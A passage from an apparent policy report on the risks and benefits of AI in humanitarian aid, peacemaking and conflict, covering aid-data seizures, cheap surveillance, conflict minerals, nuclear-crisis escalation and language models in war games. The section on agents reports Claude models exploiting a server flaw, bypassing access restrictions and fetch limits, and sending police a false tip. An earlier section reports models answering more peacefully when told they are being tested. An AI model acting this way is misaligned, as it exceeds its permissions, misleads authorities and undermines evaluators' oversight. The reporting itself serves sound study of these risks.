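Both programmes reduced violence by paying people when the rain failed, and neither needed advanced AI. A better model could make the insurance fairer by matching payments more closely to each herder's losses. The cash studies in Bangladesh and Nigeria focused on how households coped, so they don't show whether money sent before a flood has the same effect on violence.

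Preventing disputes over the rivers that India and Pakistan share might reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, whereas fewer clashes over grazing in Kenya would do almost nothing to reduce it. After the Pahalgam attack in April 2025, India suspended the treaty under which the two countries had exchanged data on those rivers. It still warned Pakistan of a flood that August, but through diplomats instead of the treaty's commission. A flood model that works without river gauges could give Pakistan its own forecasts for rivers that rise in India. It would not predict a sudden release from an Indian dam, because it relies mainly on weather data. But if a river rose much higher than the rain could explain, officials would have a reason to ask India about its dams. If the rain did explain the rise, they would have some evidence against a rumour that India had caused the flood.

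## How the same technology can add to the danger

Aid agencies need to know who people are, where they are and what they will need next. Armies and secret police want much the same information, and AI makes it cheaper for all of them to collect and use.

### Aid records in hostile hands

An agency that chooses aid recipients by computer needs a list of people to choose from. Many agencies add fingerprints, iris scans or photographs to the list so that nobody can claim twice. These details can endanger people for much longer than a name and address, because a refugee can move or use another name but can't change her fingerprints.

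The largest documented transfer of such records to a hostile government involved Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the refugees and issued the cards they needed to get aid. In 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar, the country they had fled, the names, photographs and thumbprints of at least 830,000 of them so that it could decide who might return. Most of the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them this would happen. UNHCR replied that its staff had asked families for their consent. Nobody has shown that Myanmar used the files to harm anyone.

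When the Taliban seized power in Afghanistan in August 2021, they took over several government databases of fingerprints and iris scans that foreign donors had helped pay for. Journalists had already reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were stopping buses, scanning passengers' fingerprints and killing those who turned out to belong to the security forces.

Outsiders can also steal aid records. In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross discovered that hackers had accessed its data on more than 515,000 people, including detainees and families separated by war.

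None of these cases depended on AI, but AI could make the same records more dangerous. It can match a face at a checkpoint against millions of photographs, and it makes supposedly anonymous records easier to link to named people. In a 2013 study of phone records from 1.5 million people, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people.

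Maps can guide an attack even if they name nobody. In January 2012, the Satellite Sentinel Project, which published satellite images to protect civilians in Sudan, reported on a new road in South Kordofan. Within days, rebels captured 29 Chinese road workers in the area. People who had worked on the project later worried that the report had helped the rebels, though the timing may have been a coincidence. In Syria, the UN gave Russia the coordinates of hospitals so that its pilots would avoid them, but some of those hospitals were attacked. A UN inquiry found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out several such attacks, though the attackers could have located a hospital without the UN's list.

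A live map of displacement made from phone records is much more useful to an attacker than a conflict forecast, because it shows where thousands of people are sleeping. The squares on VIEWS's forecast map are so large that a local commander already knows more than he could learn from it.

Supporters of registration reply that aid is easy to steal without it. In 2019, the World Food Programme suspended some food aid in Houthi-held parts of Yemen because people were diverting it and the authorities would not allow fingerprint registration. The Houthis objected to the agency controlling the data. People can also die when rations are stolen, which is a strong reason for some form of registration but a weaker one for keeping every fingerprint in a central database or giving a government a copy.

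### Surveillance on a small budget

A police state used to need many people to watch everyone else. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees in 1989, in a country of 16 million. Language models greatly reduce the need for such staff. Suppose a government intercepts 1,000 words a day from each of a million people. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need more than 8,000 readers. A small language model that costs ten cents per million words could process the same text for $100 a day.

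The model would make mistakes, but these may not deter the government from using it. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a population of one million, 10,000 innocent people would come under suspicion. An aid agency would reject a tool that unreliable, but a ruler who wants people to be afraid might accept it. Poor performance in local languages therefore protects people less than one might hope.

The best evidence that AI helps to suppress protest comes from China, an upper-middle-income country. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) matched records of local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition systems. Unrest led local governments to buy more of them. Places that had bought more later had less unrest under conditions that would otherwise have favoured it. In related work on trade, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition,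 especially in years of unrest.

The evidence from poorer states is thinner. Uganda bought a $126 million camera network with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei after a series of murders that police had struggled to solve. In November 2020, protests followed the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine. Police said they had arrested 836 people and were using the cameras to find suspects. The case shows that a low-income government will use such a system against protesters, but police did not say how many people they would have found without it, so how much difference it made is unclear.

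Governments that buy these systems say they reduce crime, and cameras can help catch murderers. But a democracy that installs cameras for good reasons leaves them to whatever government comes next. This gives some support to Elsey and Emerson's fear that rulers will find it cheaper to watch citizens than to win their support.

### Minerals for AI hardware

Coltan is an ore that contains tantalum, a metal used in capacitors, which store electric charge in phones, cars and servers. The mines at Rubaya in eastern Congo produce about 15% of the world's coltan. M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda, has held them since April 2024, according to a Global Witness press release published by allAfrica (2026).

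M23 taxes coltan production and trade. IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda* cites a UN estimate that coltan earns the group about $800,000 a month, and a Global Witness estimate that at least 1,400 tonnes crossed into Rwanda within a year of the takeover. The two estimates imply a levy of about $7 per kilogram. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) traces more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan and describes the mines as a main source of money for M23's war.

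It is much harder to say how much of this money comes from AI. Tantalum prices rose 158% in the first half of 2026, which Yicai Global's *AI Demand, African Supply Disruptions Send Tantalum Prices Higher* (2026) attributes both to demand for AI computing and to trouble at African mines. One of those mines was Rubaya, where a collapse on 28 January killed more than 200 people and interrupted supplies (Argus Media, 2026). The price rise therefore doesn't measure AI's share. Global Witness warns only that demand from AI and data centres "could accelerate harms". AI did not start the war, since M23 first rebelled in 2012 and took Rubaya two years before this price rise.

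Higher prices can still worsen the conflict. If M23 charges a fixed amount per kilogram, traders and miners gain first from a price rise, but the group can raise its levy, and its rivals have more reason to attack. Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) found that when the coltan price surged in 2000, during a boom in demand for consumer electronics, armed groups responded by taking control of villages with coltan and taxing them.

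In Myanmar, the link to AI is weaker. The Kachin Independence Army, which is fighting the military government, captured the main rare-earth mining area in late 2024 and taxes exports to China. Myanmar's heavy rare earths go mostly into powerful magnets for electric cars and wind turbines. Hard drives also contain magnets, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason for this trade. Tin from Wa State, which Myanmar's largest ethnic army controls, is more closely linked to AI because manufacturers use tin to solder all kinds of circuit boards.

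Refusing to buy from war zones may also do harm. A 2010 US law required companies to report whether their products contained minerals from Congo or its neighbours, and many buyers stopped buying from the region. Nik Stoop and colleagues (2018) found that fighting and looting then increased in areas with many gold mines, probably because armed groups moved from tin and coltan to gold, which is easier to smuggle. Miners also lost their incomes. This is a good argument against careless boycotts, but buyers are still responsible for checking where their tantalum comes from.

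### How AI could speed up a nuclear crisis

Few governments seem to want a computer to decide on a nuclear launch, according to Maas and colleagues. The Soviet Union came closest with a system called Perimeter, which officials could switch on in a crisis. If sensors then detected a nuclear attack and the system lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the country's missiles with only a few people involved.

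Maas and colleagues describe several less direct ways for AI to make nuclear war more likely, and the loss of time is among the most important. In a crisis between India and Pakistan, it might happen as follows:

1. Indian software detects Pakistani missile launchers leaving their base and rates this as a likely preparation for attack.
2. Indian officials believe that Pakistan's systems also work very fast, so they think they have only minutes to respond.
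3. They move their own missiles out of danger.
4. Pakistani software detects that movement and rates it as a likely preparation for attack.
5. Pakistan responds before anyone has checked whether the first warning was correct.

The launchers may have left their base only to avoid being hit. The software can also add to the danger even if it is less capable than each side fears. Maas and colleagues point out that a mistaken belief about an enemy's AI can push leaders to act too soon.

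AI could also help a third party start a war. A militant group that wanted India and Pakistan to fight might use it to forge evidence of an attack or disrupt a warning system. Even attempts to make nuclear forces safer can backfire, because each added automated check makes the system more complicated and may lead its operators to trust it too much.

In March 2022, in an accident that did not involve AI, India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed more than 100 km inside the country and killed nobody. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India admitted the error two days later. If the missile had landed during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan's commanders would have had much more reason to treat it as an attack.

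People who favour military AI can draw the opposite lesson from this case. Better software might recognise a lone missile as a probable accident, or find the mistake in a false alarm before a tired officer could, which would give leaders more time. Whether AI makes a crisis safer depends partly on whether commanders use that time to check the evidence or strike sooner instead. Military competition pushes them to strike sooner, since each side fears that the other will.

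### Language models in simulated wars

Armed forces are more likely to use language models to suggest options than to launch weapons, so researchers have tested what the models suggest. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides privately assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

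The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The closest any came was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This suggests that time pressure is dangerous, although the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

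Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never did, but the simulation imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one, and this rule twice turned GPT-5.2's smaller nuclear attack or final threat into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, questions how Payne designed and interpreted the rule. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the 95% figure that headlines emphasized refers to threats and signalling, not all-out war.

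Models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often in a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Eight models answered each version of a question five times. In the crises, they chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the share of answers in which they chose either to threaten or to use them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

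The advice also depended on which country was asking. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear threats or use was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. India was among the three lowest. This may reflect the countries' declared policies rather than prejudice, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while India has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model that repeats a state's declared policy back to its officials may make a threat seem like the normal next step.

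The answers often changed when the same question was repeated, which is more worrying for anyone who wants advice. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. An official who asked only once would not know this. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

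*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three older models in simulated air wars between six invented countries. The models' options included strikes on hospitals, refugee camps and other civilian sites. Each model ran 30 simulations. Llama 3.1 chose at least one such strike in 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 17%. These strikes were a small share of the models' actions, but in a real war each could kill hundreds of people. Llama averaged 3.5 of them among the 252 actions in each simulation.

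### Why the simulations may mislead

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that these tests reveal more about language models than about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats much more than how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. If this is right, a model can sound like a strategist without having learned the caution that officials show in private.

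The format of the tests also matters. In Payne's games, a player can win and nobody dies. Jensen and colleagues made the models choose from a short list of responses, so they couldn't send a private message or ask for more information. When "None of the above" was added to a sample of the crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time. The study also didn't compare the models' answers with those of human experts, so it can't show whether 8% or 23% is unusually aggressive.

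A test can also make a model look too peaceful. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and varied facts such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The average score was 20.7. When he added a sentence telling the model that he was testing it for alignment with human values, every model's score fell, and the average dropped to 7.3. The chance of success mattered most for 17 models before he added the sentence, while the number of civilian victims mattered most for 12 afterward.

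A military buyer could therefore test a model, find it cautious and get bolder advice from it later. We can't estimate from these results how likely this is to cause a war, because a real system would have its own instructions, documents and staff. But the results are a good reason not to rely on a single answer from a model in a crisis, and a fairly good reason to doubt a supplier's safety scores.

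Armies already use simpler AI to choose targets. In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before a strike. Israel's army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the people formally in control sometimes had little chance to notice a mistake.

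### Autonomous weapons and human control

For more than a decade, governments have been discussing weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. On 21 November 2026, 128 states at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban. The United States and Russia were among those reluctant to accept binding rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the outcome included no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

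Such an agreement would matter most for ordinary wars. Maas and colleagues consider autonomous weapons alone unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because an attacker would have to build and pay for enormous numbers of them. They are much more concerned about AI in and around nuclear forces. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, have said in some form that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Israel and North Korea have not. These promises still allow software to be used to describe the situation and suggest options to the person deciding, and language models are most likely to be used for those tasks.

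### Who gets dangerous capabilities first

A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital repair them or a criminal exploit them. Rich countries can respond by hiring security specialists, updating their systems and stockpiling medicines, but many poorer countries lack the staff and money to do this. In 2022, criminals disabled computer systems across Costa Rica's government, including the finance ministry, and the president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica was richer and better governed than most middle-income countries, and the attackers did not need advanced AI.

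The argument for restricting access is that a company might judge a model safe to release because its own country has prepared, while an armed group in a weak state can use the same model against a government that has not. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall it. Cheap drones are a partial precedent. In Myanmar, resistance groups used commercial drones very effectively for several years before the army acquired enough drones and jamming equipment. Many people would consider those groups' cause just, but jihadists in the Sahel have adopted the same technology.

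Delaying a model's release protects poorer countries less than this argument may suggest. Suppose a rich country needs one year to prepare for a dangerous new ability and a poor one needs six. A one-year delay would give the rich country all the time it needs, but leave the poor country exposed for five years. The delay would have to last a very long time to protect the poor country, unless somebody used it to help that country build defences.

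Supporters of open access argue that restriction creates a different danger, because countries that can only rent AI from foreign companies may lose it when they most need it. In March 2025, during the war with Russia, the United States temporarily stopped Ukraine from using a service that supplied commercial satellite images. The famine alert system FEWS NET went offline the same year because of a US government decision. An open-weight model keeps working even if a donor, company or foreign government withdraws its support. Local engineers can also adapt it to languages that no company finds profitable to serve.

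Restricting access to AI may also fail to stop the worst users. A well-funded armed group can buy stolen access or get help from a foreign government, while a health ministry that obeys the rules has no access. The ministry would then have to defend itself against attackers with better tools.

Both sides have a point, and the case for restricting access depends largely on the ability. It is strongest for abilities that could help cause mass death and that few honest users need. Preventing a catastrophe does not require withholding flood forecasts or Hausa translation from the public. FAS recommends delaying and limiting broad access to abilities that favour attackers while strengthening defensive uses, and warns that resilience is no excuse for failing to prevent avoidable risks. Computer security is the hardest case because a defender in Malawi needs much the same tool as the attacker. Giving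 trusted defenders early access would help, but at present companies in a few countries would decide whom to trust.

### Which harms a project causes

An aid or peace project is responsible for a harm to the extent that it makes the harm more likely or more serious than it would have been otherwise. By this standard, aid agencies are most responsible when they collect dangerous records, because data that was never collected can't be stolen. The Rohingya case is harder to judge. Bangladesh had begun its own fingerprint registration before the joint programme with UNHCR, so Myanmar might have received a similar list without UNHCR. But the refugees needed UNHCR's card to get aid, which made it hard for them to refuse to register.

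Most surveillance would happen without humanitarian projects, as Uganda's purchase of cameras did. A donor bears more responsibility if it pays for a national identity system that police can search, or if it trains software that officials can easily use against critics. Publishing the Sudanese and Kenyan hate-speech models has slightly increased what a government can do, though a government with money could buy a commercial product instead.

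A single humanitarian project that uses AI adds very little to the money armed groups make from minerals. Coltan brings M23 about $9.6 million a year. If AI accounts for a quarter of the demand for tantalum, and humanitarian work for one ten-thousandth of all AI use, the humanitarian share of M23's coltan income would be $240 a year. An agency that wanted to protect people in Congo would do far more good by securing its database than by giving up its chatbot. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a company that is building dozens of data centres, because its demand for minerals is much larger.

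Military AI is also mostly independent of peace work, since armies would develop it even if mediators never used language models. The connection is closer when an aid agency and an army share a supplier. In 2019, the World Food Programme announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir, an American company that also sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The programme said Palantir would not have access to data that could identify recipients. Palantir would have kept its military customers without this agreement, but work on food aid may improve its products and reputation. That benefit is hard to measure, and it probably matters much less than the risk to recipients if the promise about their data were broken.

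## The conditions for a net reduction in risk

Before an AI tool reaches anyone in danger, a donor or aid agency can check most of the factors that determine whether it will do more good than harm. Eight conditions cover the main ways such tools fail, though not all of them apply to every tool. For example, a rainfall forecast contains no personal data, and mapping flood damage from space doesn't require a militia's consent.

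### Better than a simple method

A tool should make fewer serious mistakes than the cheapest reasonable alternative, such as a keyword search or a list of the poorest districts. This should hold in the place and language where people will use it. Otherwise the agency takes on new costs and dangers without any benefit.

An evaluator can run both methods on recent cases that the developer hasn't seen and count the mistakes that matter, such as hungry families who get no food. This takes a fairly large sample. In rural Togo, choosing people by phone records missed 53% of poor people, compared with 59% when choosing by occupation. To be reasonably sure of such a small difference, an evaluator could need to check about 1,000 poor households for each method. Slides from a mediation panel, published by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2026), include a suggestion to make such results public,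 like the label on a food packet.

Programmes meet this condition more often than any of the others. Besides the Togo result, the hate-speech model that Build Up trained with Sudanese practitioners beat their old keyword tool, and India's monsoon forecast beat a statistical model of past seasons. But a tool that meets the condition in one place may not meet it in another. Build Up's Kenyan model found fewer polarising posts than a general one. Kryshtal tested chatbots only in English, so a model that did well might still mishandle the same questions in Kurdish.

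### Someone who can catch the mistakes

Human review protects people only if the reviewer knows enough to spot an error, has time to look for it and can reject the output. The Centre for International Law's *Peace in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a warning from Martin Wählisch, who studies AI and conflict at the University of Birmingham, that a "human in the loop" can become a "false comfort" when people merely approve outputs they cannot question. Another speaker, Samuel White, said that an enemy who tampers with a system's training data can change its behaviour without the user noticing. The user would then discover the problem only by comparing the system's outputs with actual events.

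An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by inserting known mistakes into the tool's output on an ordinary working day. In the International Rescue Committee's trial of its Signpost assistant, 23% of answers failed. If moderators catch nine bad answers out of ten, about one reply in 43 goes out with a fault. If they are tired and catch only six out of ten, it is about one in 11. Annan writes that the charity builds nothing that a person can't audit, but Signpost's pass rate doesn't show how many bad answers moderators catch.

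CMI's consultation in Yemen came close to meeting the condition, because staff who knew the subject checked the software's summaries and corrected its mistakes. The volunteers in Sudan often had nobody qualified to do this.

### Money committed before the warning

A forecast needs a written plan that states what level of risk will trigger action, how much money will follow and who will release it. The plan can move the hard decision to a calmer time, before anyone knows which district will get the money. It can't create the political will that Hawke, in her essay for the Kroc Institute, finds missing.

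*Structural dilemmas of PeaceTech* (2026) argues that unheeded alerts are a structural problem in the field and calls for response protocols tied to funding. A donor can test a protocol by running it on an old forecast, without notice, and timing how long the money takes to arrive. If a forecast gives five days' warning of a flood but payment takes seven, improving the forecast's accuracy without extending the warning won't get cash to anyone before the flood.

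The 2020 flood payments in Bangladesh and Kenya's insurance for herders both met this condition without advanced AI. Conflict forecasting had not met it by 2026, when PRIO was still working on its automatic rules. This gap will be hard to close completely because a government that might attack its own citizens will not agree in advance to let peacekeepers in, even if it would agree in advance to accept flood money.

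### Data that an agency can destroy

An agency should collect only the data a task requires and be able to destroy it, including backups and suppliers' copies. Data that an agency keeps can be seized, as when the Taliban captured fingerprint databases. The agency cannot delete a copy that a government holds, so it has to settle how the data will be deleted before sharing anything.

A simple test of whether records can be deleted is to register an invented person, order the deletion of her record and then search every system for it. A harder test is to time how long staff take to wipe everything, since they might have only hours before an armed group arrives. Deleting records doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. This matters little for a model that estimates poverty, but a lot for a language model trained on confidential messages.

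Few agencies, if any, appear to have published the results of such a drill, but one good design already exists. Under a 2019 policy, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can use fingerprints in aid distributions by storing them on a card that the recipient keeps and can destroy, with no central database.

Deleting records can conflict with accountability, because an official can't review a decision without its records. An agency could keep the records for a fixed appeal period, perhaps 90 days, and then destroy them.

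### Little help to an attacker

Even data without names can help an attacker, so an agency should find out what its tool would add to what armed groups already know. It could give one team of analysts only the information that a local commander could see or buy, and give a second team the tool's output as well. If the second team finds a camp or convoy much sooner, the agency should restrict access or not build the tool.

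VIEWS's coarse forecasts would probably pass this test. A public, live map of displaced people would probably fail, though the same map might be safe enough if it were shown only to a few relief coordinators after a day's delay. The test can miss risks, because an attacker may later combine the output with data the analysts didn't have.

### A named person and a way to appeal

When software contributes to a decision, staff can blame the software and the supplier can blame the staff. *AI and the New Shape of Democratic Power and Peace Processes* (Jankin, Perdomo and colleagues, 2026) advises public bodies to make one senior person accountable for each AI system. The report, written for the Folke Bernadotte Academy, Sweden's peace and security agency, also recommends recording the inputs, model version, operator and outcome of AI-assisted decisions in public services. Before a service expands,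 people should also have a clearly signposted way to appeal.

An evaluator can test an appeal system by visiting rejected households, identifying some that clearly qualified, helping them to appeal, and recording how many succeed and how long it takes. The sample has to include people without phones. Togo's Novissi programme would probably have failed this test because it relied on a telephone hotline.

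Appeals also work only for people who know something went wrong. A refugee who gets bad legal advice from Signpost may never find out, and villagers can't contest a conflict forecast they never see. The agency then has to look for its own mistakes, for example by checking a random sample of past answers.

### Service without the supplier, the donor or the internet

People who come to rely on a service may be worse off if it disappears than if they had never had it, because they may have abandoned older methods. The loss of the famine alert system FEWS NET in 2025 shows how quickly a service can disappear. *Structural dilemmas of PeaceTech* lists service continuity among the safeguards the field needs, and warns about corporate control of cloud services and satellite internet.

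The obvious test is to switch the tool off for a week, with staff ready to restore it if anyone is in danger. Bangladesh's cyclone volunteers would pass, because they can go door to door with a warning that arrived by radio. An open-weight model on an agency's own computer would also pass, unless the agency lost the donor who funds the model's maintenance.

CMI's consultation in Yemen, which relied on WhatsApp and OpenAI, would not meet this condition. Its live dialogues in Sudan, which according to CMI ran on a platform called Remesh, would not meet it either. But losing a supplier would only delay a consultation, so the condition matters much more for an advice line that people use every day.

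### Acceptance by the parties

A mediator who uses a tool that one side distrusts may lose that side's trust as well. Jankin and colleagues note that parties may refuse to share information with an AI system if it could expose their weaknesses, or may feed it misleading signals. In its slides, UNCITRAL asks whether a mediator who presents an AI's proposed settlement without changing it is still just preparing for the talks or has begun to intervene in them. It also asks whether access to AI gives one party an unfair advantage.

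Mediators should at least tell participants that AI is in use. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* include a sample statement for this. Participants who know about a tool may still not accept it, so a mediator could ask both sides to try it on an old incident that they agree about, then have them sign rules for its use before it produces any new findings. The main test of acceptance is whether a side stays in the mediation after a finding it dislikes.

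AI tools for monitoring ceasefires still have major gaps. Hala Systems, a company that has worked in Yemen and Ukraine, uses AI to detect new fortifications and vehicle tracks in satellite images. It also attaches a cryptographic timestamp to each piece of evidence, which shows whether anyone has altered the evidence since, but not whether the software interpreted the image correctly. Jankin and colleagues believe that such systems increase confidence between the parties, but they describe no case in which both sides accepted a finding that one of them had broken a ceasefire.

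Cameras and drones also affect the people who live under them. Rafael Dean Brown, who advised the Qatari hosts of Colombian peace talks, told the Centre for International Law's webinar that monitoring without clear legal limits and community consent can damage trust, privacy and dignity.

This condition suits mediation, where both sides have to cooperate, but it would make no sense for human rights monitoring. The Rapid Support Forces, for example, would never have agreed to let researchers track the siege of El Fasher.

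### What agents add

With a chatbot, a reviewer can stop a bad answer before anyone acts on it. An agent may already have acted by the time anyone looks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
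- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched webpages for it.

Anthropic reports that these cases had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. In the best-known case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working through a test in which it had to invent tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching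 the description in the area".

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that police complained they did not hear from Anthropic about the tip for months. In a war, an AI model might similarly submit a false report of a ceasefire violation, and an army might respond within an hour.

An agency that uses AI agents therefore needs safeguards beyond the eight conditions. Software outside the model has to limit what the agent can reach, because the model may continue despite an instruction or a partial block. A person has to approve any action the agent can't undo, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file. CMI advises users to set an agent's boundaries and review its outputs, but review comes too late if the agent has already sent a message. Somebody has to read the log of the agent's actions every day and be able to cancel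 its passwords at once.

Developers should test agents on copies of websites instead of real ones. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. An aid agency could also plant a locked file of invented names, give the agent an urgent task that the file would make easier, and see whether it tries to bypass the lock.

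These cases don't show how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary aid work, because the task that led to the false tip was loosely defined, and such tasks make odd behaviour more likely. Many uses in aid and mediation need nothing more powerful than an agent that sorts reports on a computer with no outside connection, and such an agent could not have contacted the police.

### Existing rules and whom they bind

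CMI launched its ten *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* in March 2026. The table compares them with the main recommendations from Jankin and colleagues. A dash means the source doesn't address the condition.

| Condition | CMI | Jankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beats a simple method | Use AI only where it demonstrably adds value | First identify what existing methods can't do |
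| Someone can catch mistakes | Treat outputs critically; people decide | Let people override the system |
| Money committed in advance | – | – |
| Data limited and destroyable | Rigorous data protection; nothing on deletion | Lawful, responsible data; nothing on deletion |
| Named person and appeals | People stay responsible; no appeal route | One senior owner; an appeal route |
| Survives losses | – | Manual fallback, exit rights, lasting funding |
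| Little help to attackers | Must not enable surveillance or repression | Controls against abuse of public platforms |
| Parties accept it | Informed consent and a choice about using AI | Disclose when AI summarises people's views |

CMI is stronger on consent. Jankin and colleagues are more specific about who does what, but their most detailed controls are for election authorities, public services and citizen-engagement platforms. For peace processes, they mainly call for shared norms and urge organisations to develop their own safeguards. CMI's principles are hard to test. For example, two people could disagree about whether a consultation "demonstrably adds value", and the principles include no way to settle it.

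Neither set of rules requires funding to be arranged before a warning, probably because both cover how to use AI rather than what governments do afterwards. This is a serious omission for early warning, because the response fails more often than the forecast.

Atalan and colleagues recommend training for mediators, operational rules and partnerships for secure adoption. Following these recommendations would help organisations catch mistakes and protect data.

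None of these documents binds anyone outside the organisation that wrote it. CMI's principles are a promise by CMI, with no outside body to enforce them. Atalan's and Jankin's recommendations are advice, and Jankin's report does not necessarily represent the policy of the Swedish agency that published it. UNCITRAL's slides present rules on disclosure, testing and confidentiality as options for discussion.

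The ICRC's internal policy, *Building a Responsible Humanitarian Approach*, is meant to help its staff learn about AI and explore its uses safely. A draft by the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2025) restates the ICRC's position that staff must judge every choice of technology against neutrality, independence and impartiality. These principles matter when an agency chooses a supplier that also works for an army, but they don't set a threshold for an acceptable choice. Devidal (2024), in *Trying to square the circle*, reflects on drafting the ICRC's policy while humanitarian organisations were "struggling to find effective safeguards".

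Since 2022, UN bodies have shared ten ethical principles for AI, including ones on necessity, privacy, human oversight and accountability. But the UN is generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a refugee wrongly rejected by a UN agency's AI system usually has to rely on that agency's own complaints process.

Data protection law is stricter than any of these AI rules for the organisations it covers. CMI is based in Helsinki, so European law requires it to limit the personal data it collects and, in many cases, to delete a person's data on request, even if that person lives in Yemen. Kenya and Nigeria have data protection laws too, though their regulators have far less money.

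Contracts are the most practical way to make the other conditions binding. Jankin and colleagues want contracts with suppliers to include rights to audit the system and to leave, and a duty to report incidents. A donor could go further and hold back part of a grant until the agency has passed a deletion drill or a week without the tool. These tests would give small local groups more work, so the donor should pay for them.

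### A chance too small to measure

A programme could meet all eight conditions and still add slightly to the risk of a global catastrophe. An illustrative sum shows how little it would take. Imagine a programme that saves 1,000 lives a year but adds a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an event that kills 100 million people. The average yearly loss is:

100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000 lives.

Suppose a programme saves 1,000 lives a year but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The added risk would take an average of 1,000 lives a year and cancel the benefit, although in almost every year observers would see 1,000 people saved and nobody harmed. If the added chance were 1 in a million, the loss would average 100 lives a year and the programme would be well worth having. At 1 in 10,000, it would do ten times as much harm as good. People who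 think a catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, because a society might never recover from it, would set the highest acceptable chance below 1 in 100,000.

Evaluators cannot measure a chance this small by observing outcomes. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 a year, they would need about 300,000 years of such programmes without a catastrophe. Even with 1,000 programmes running at once, that would take 300 years, and by then the technology and the world's weapons would be very different. If a catastrophe did happen, evaluators would still have to work out whether the programme had caused it.

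The alternative is to estimate the probability of each step towards the catastrophe and multiply the results. But if there are three steps and each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the true probability behind an estimate of 1 in 100,000 could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. The average yearly loss would then be between one life and a million. The errors would probably partly cancel out, but the plausible range would still be far too wide to tell a good programme from a terrible one.

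### Precaution or a plausible route

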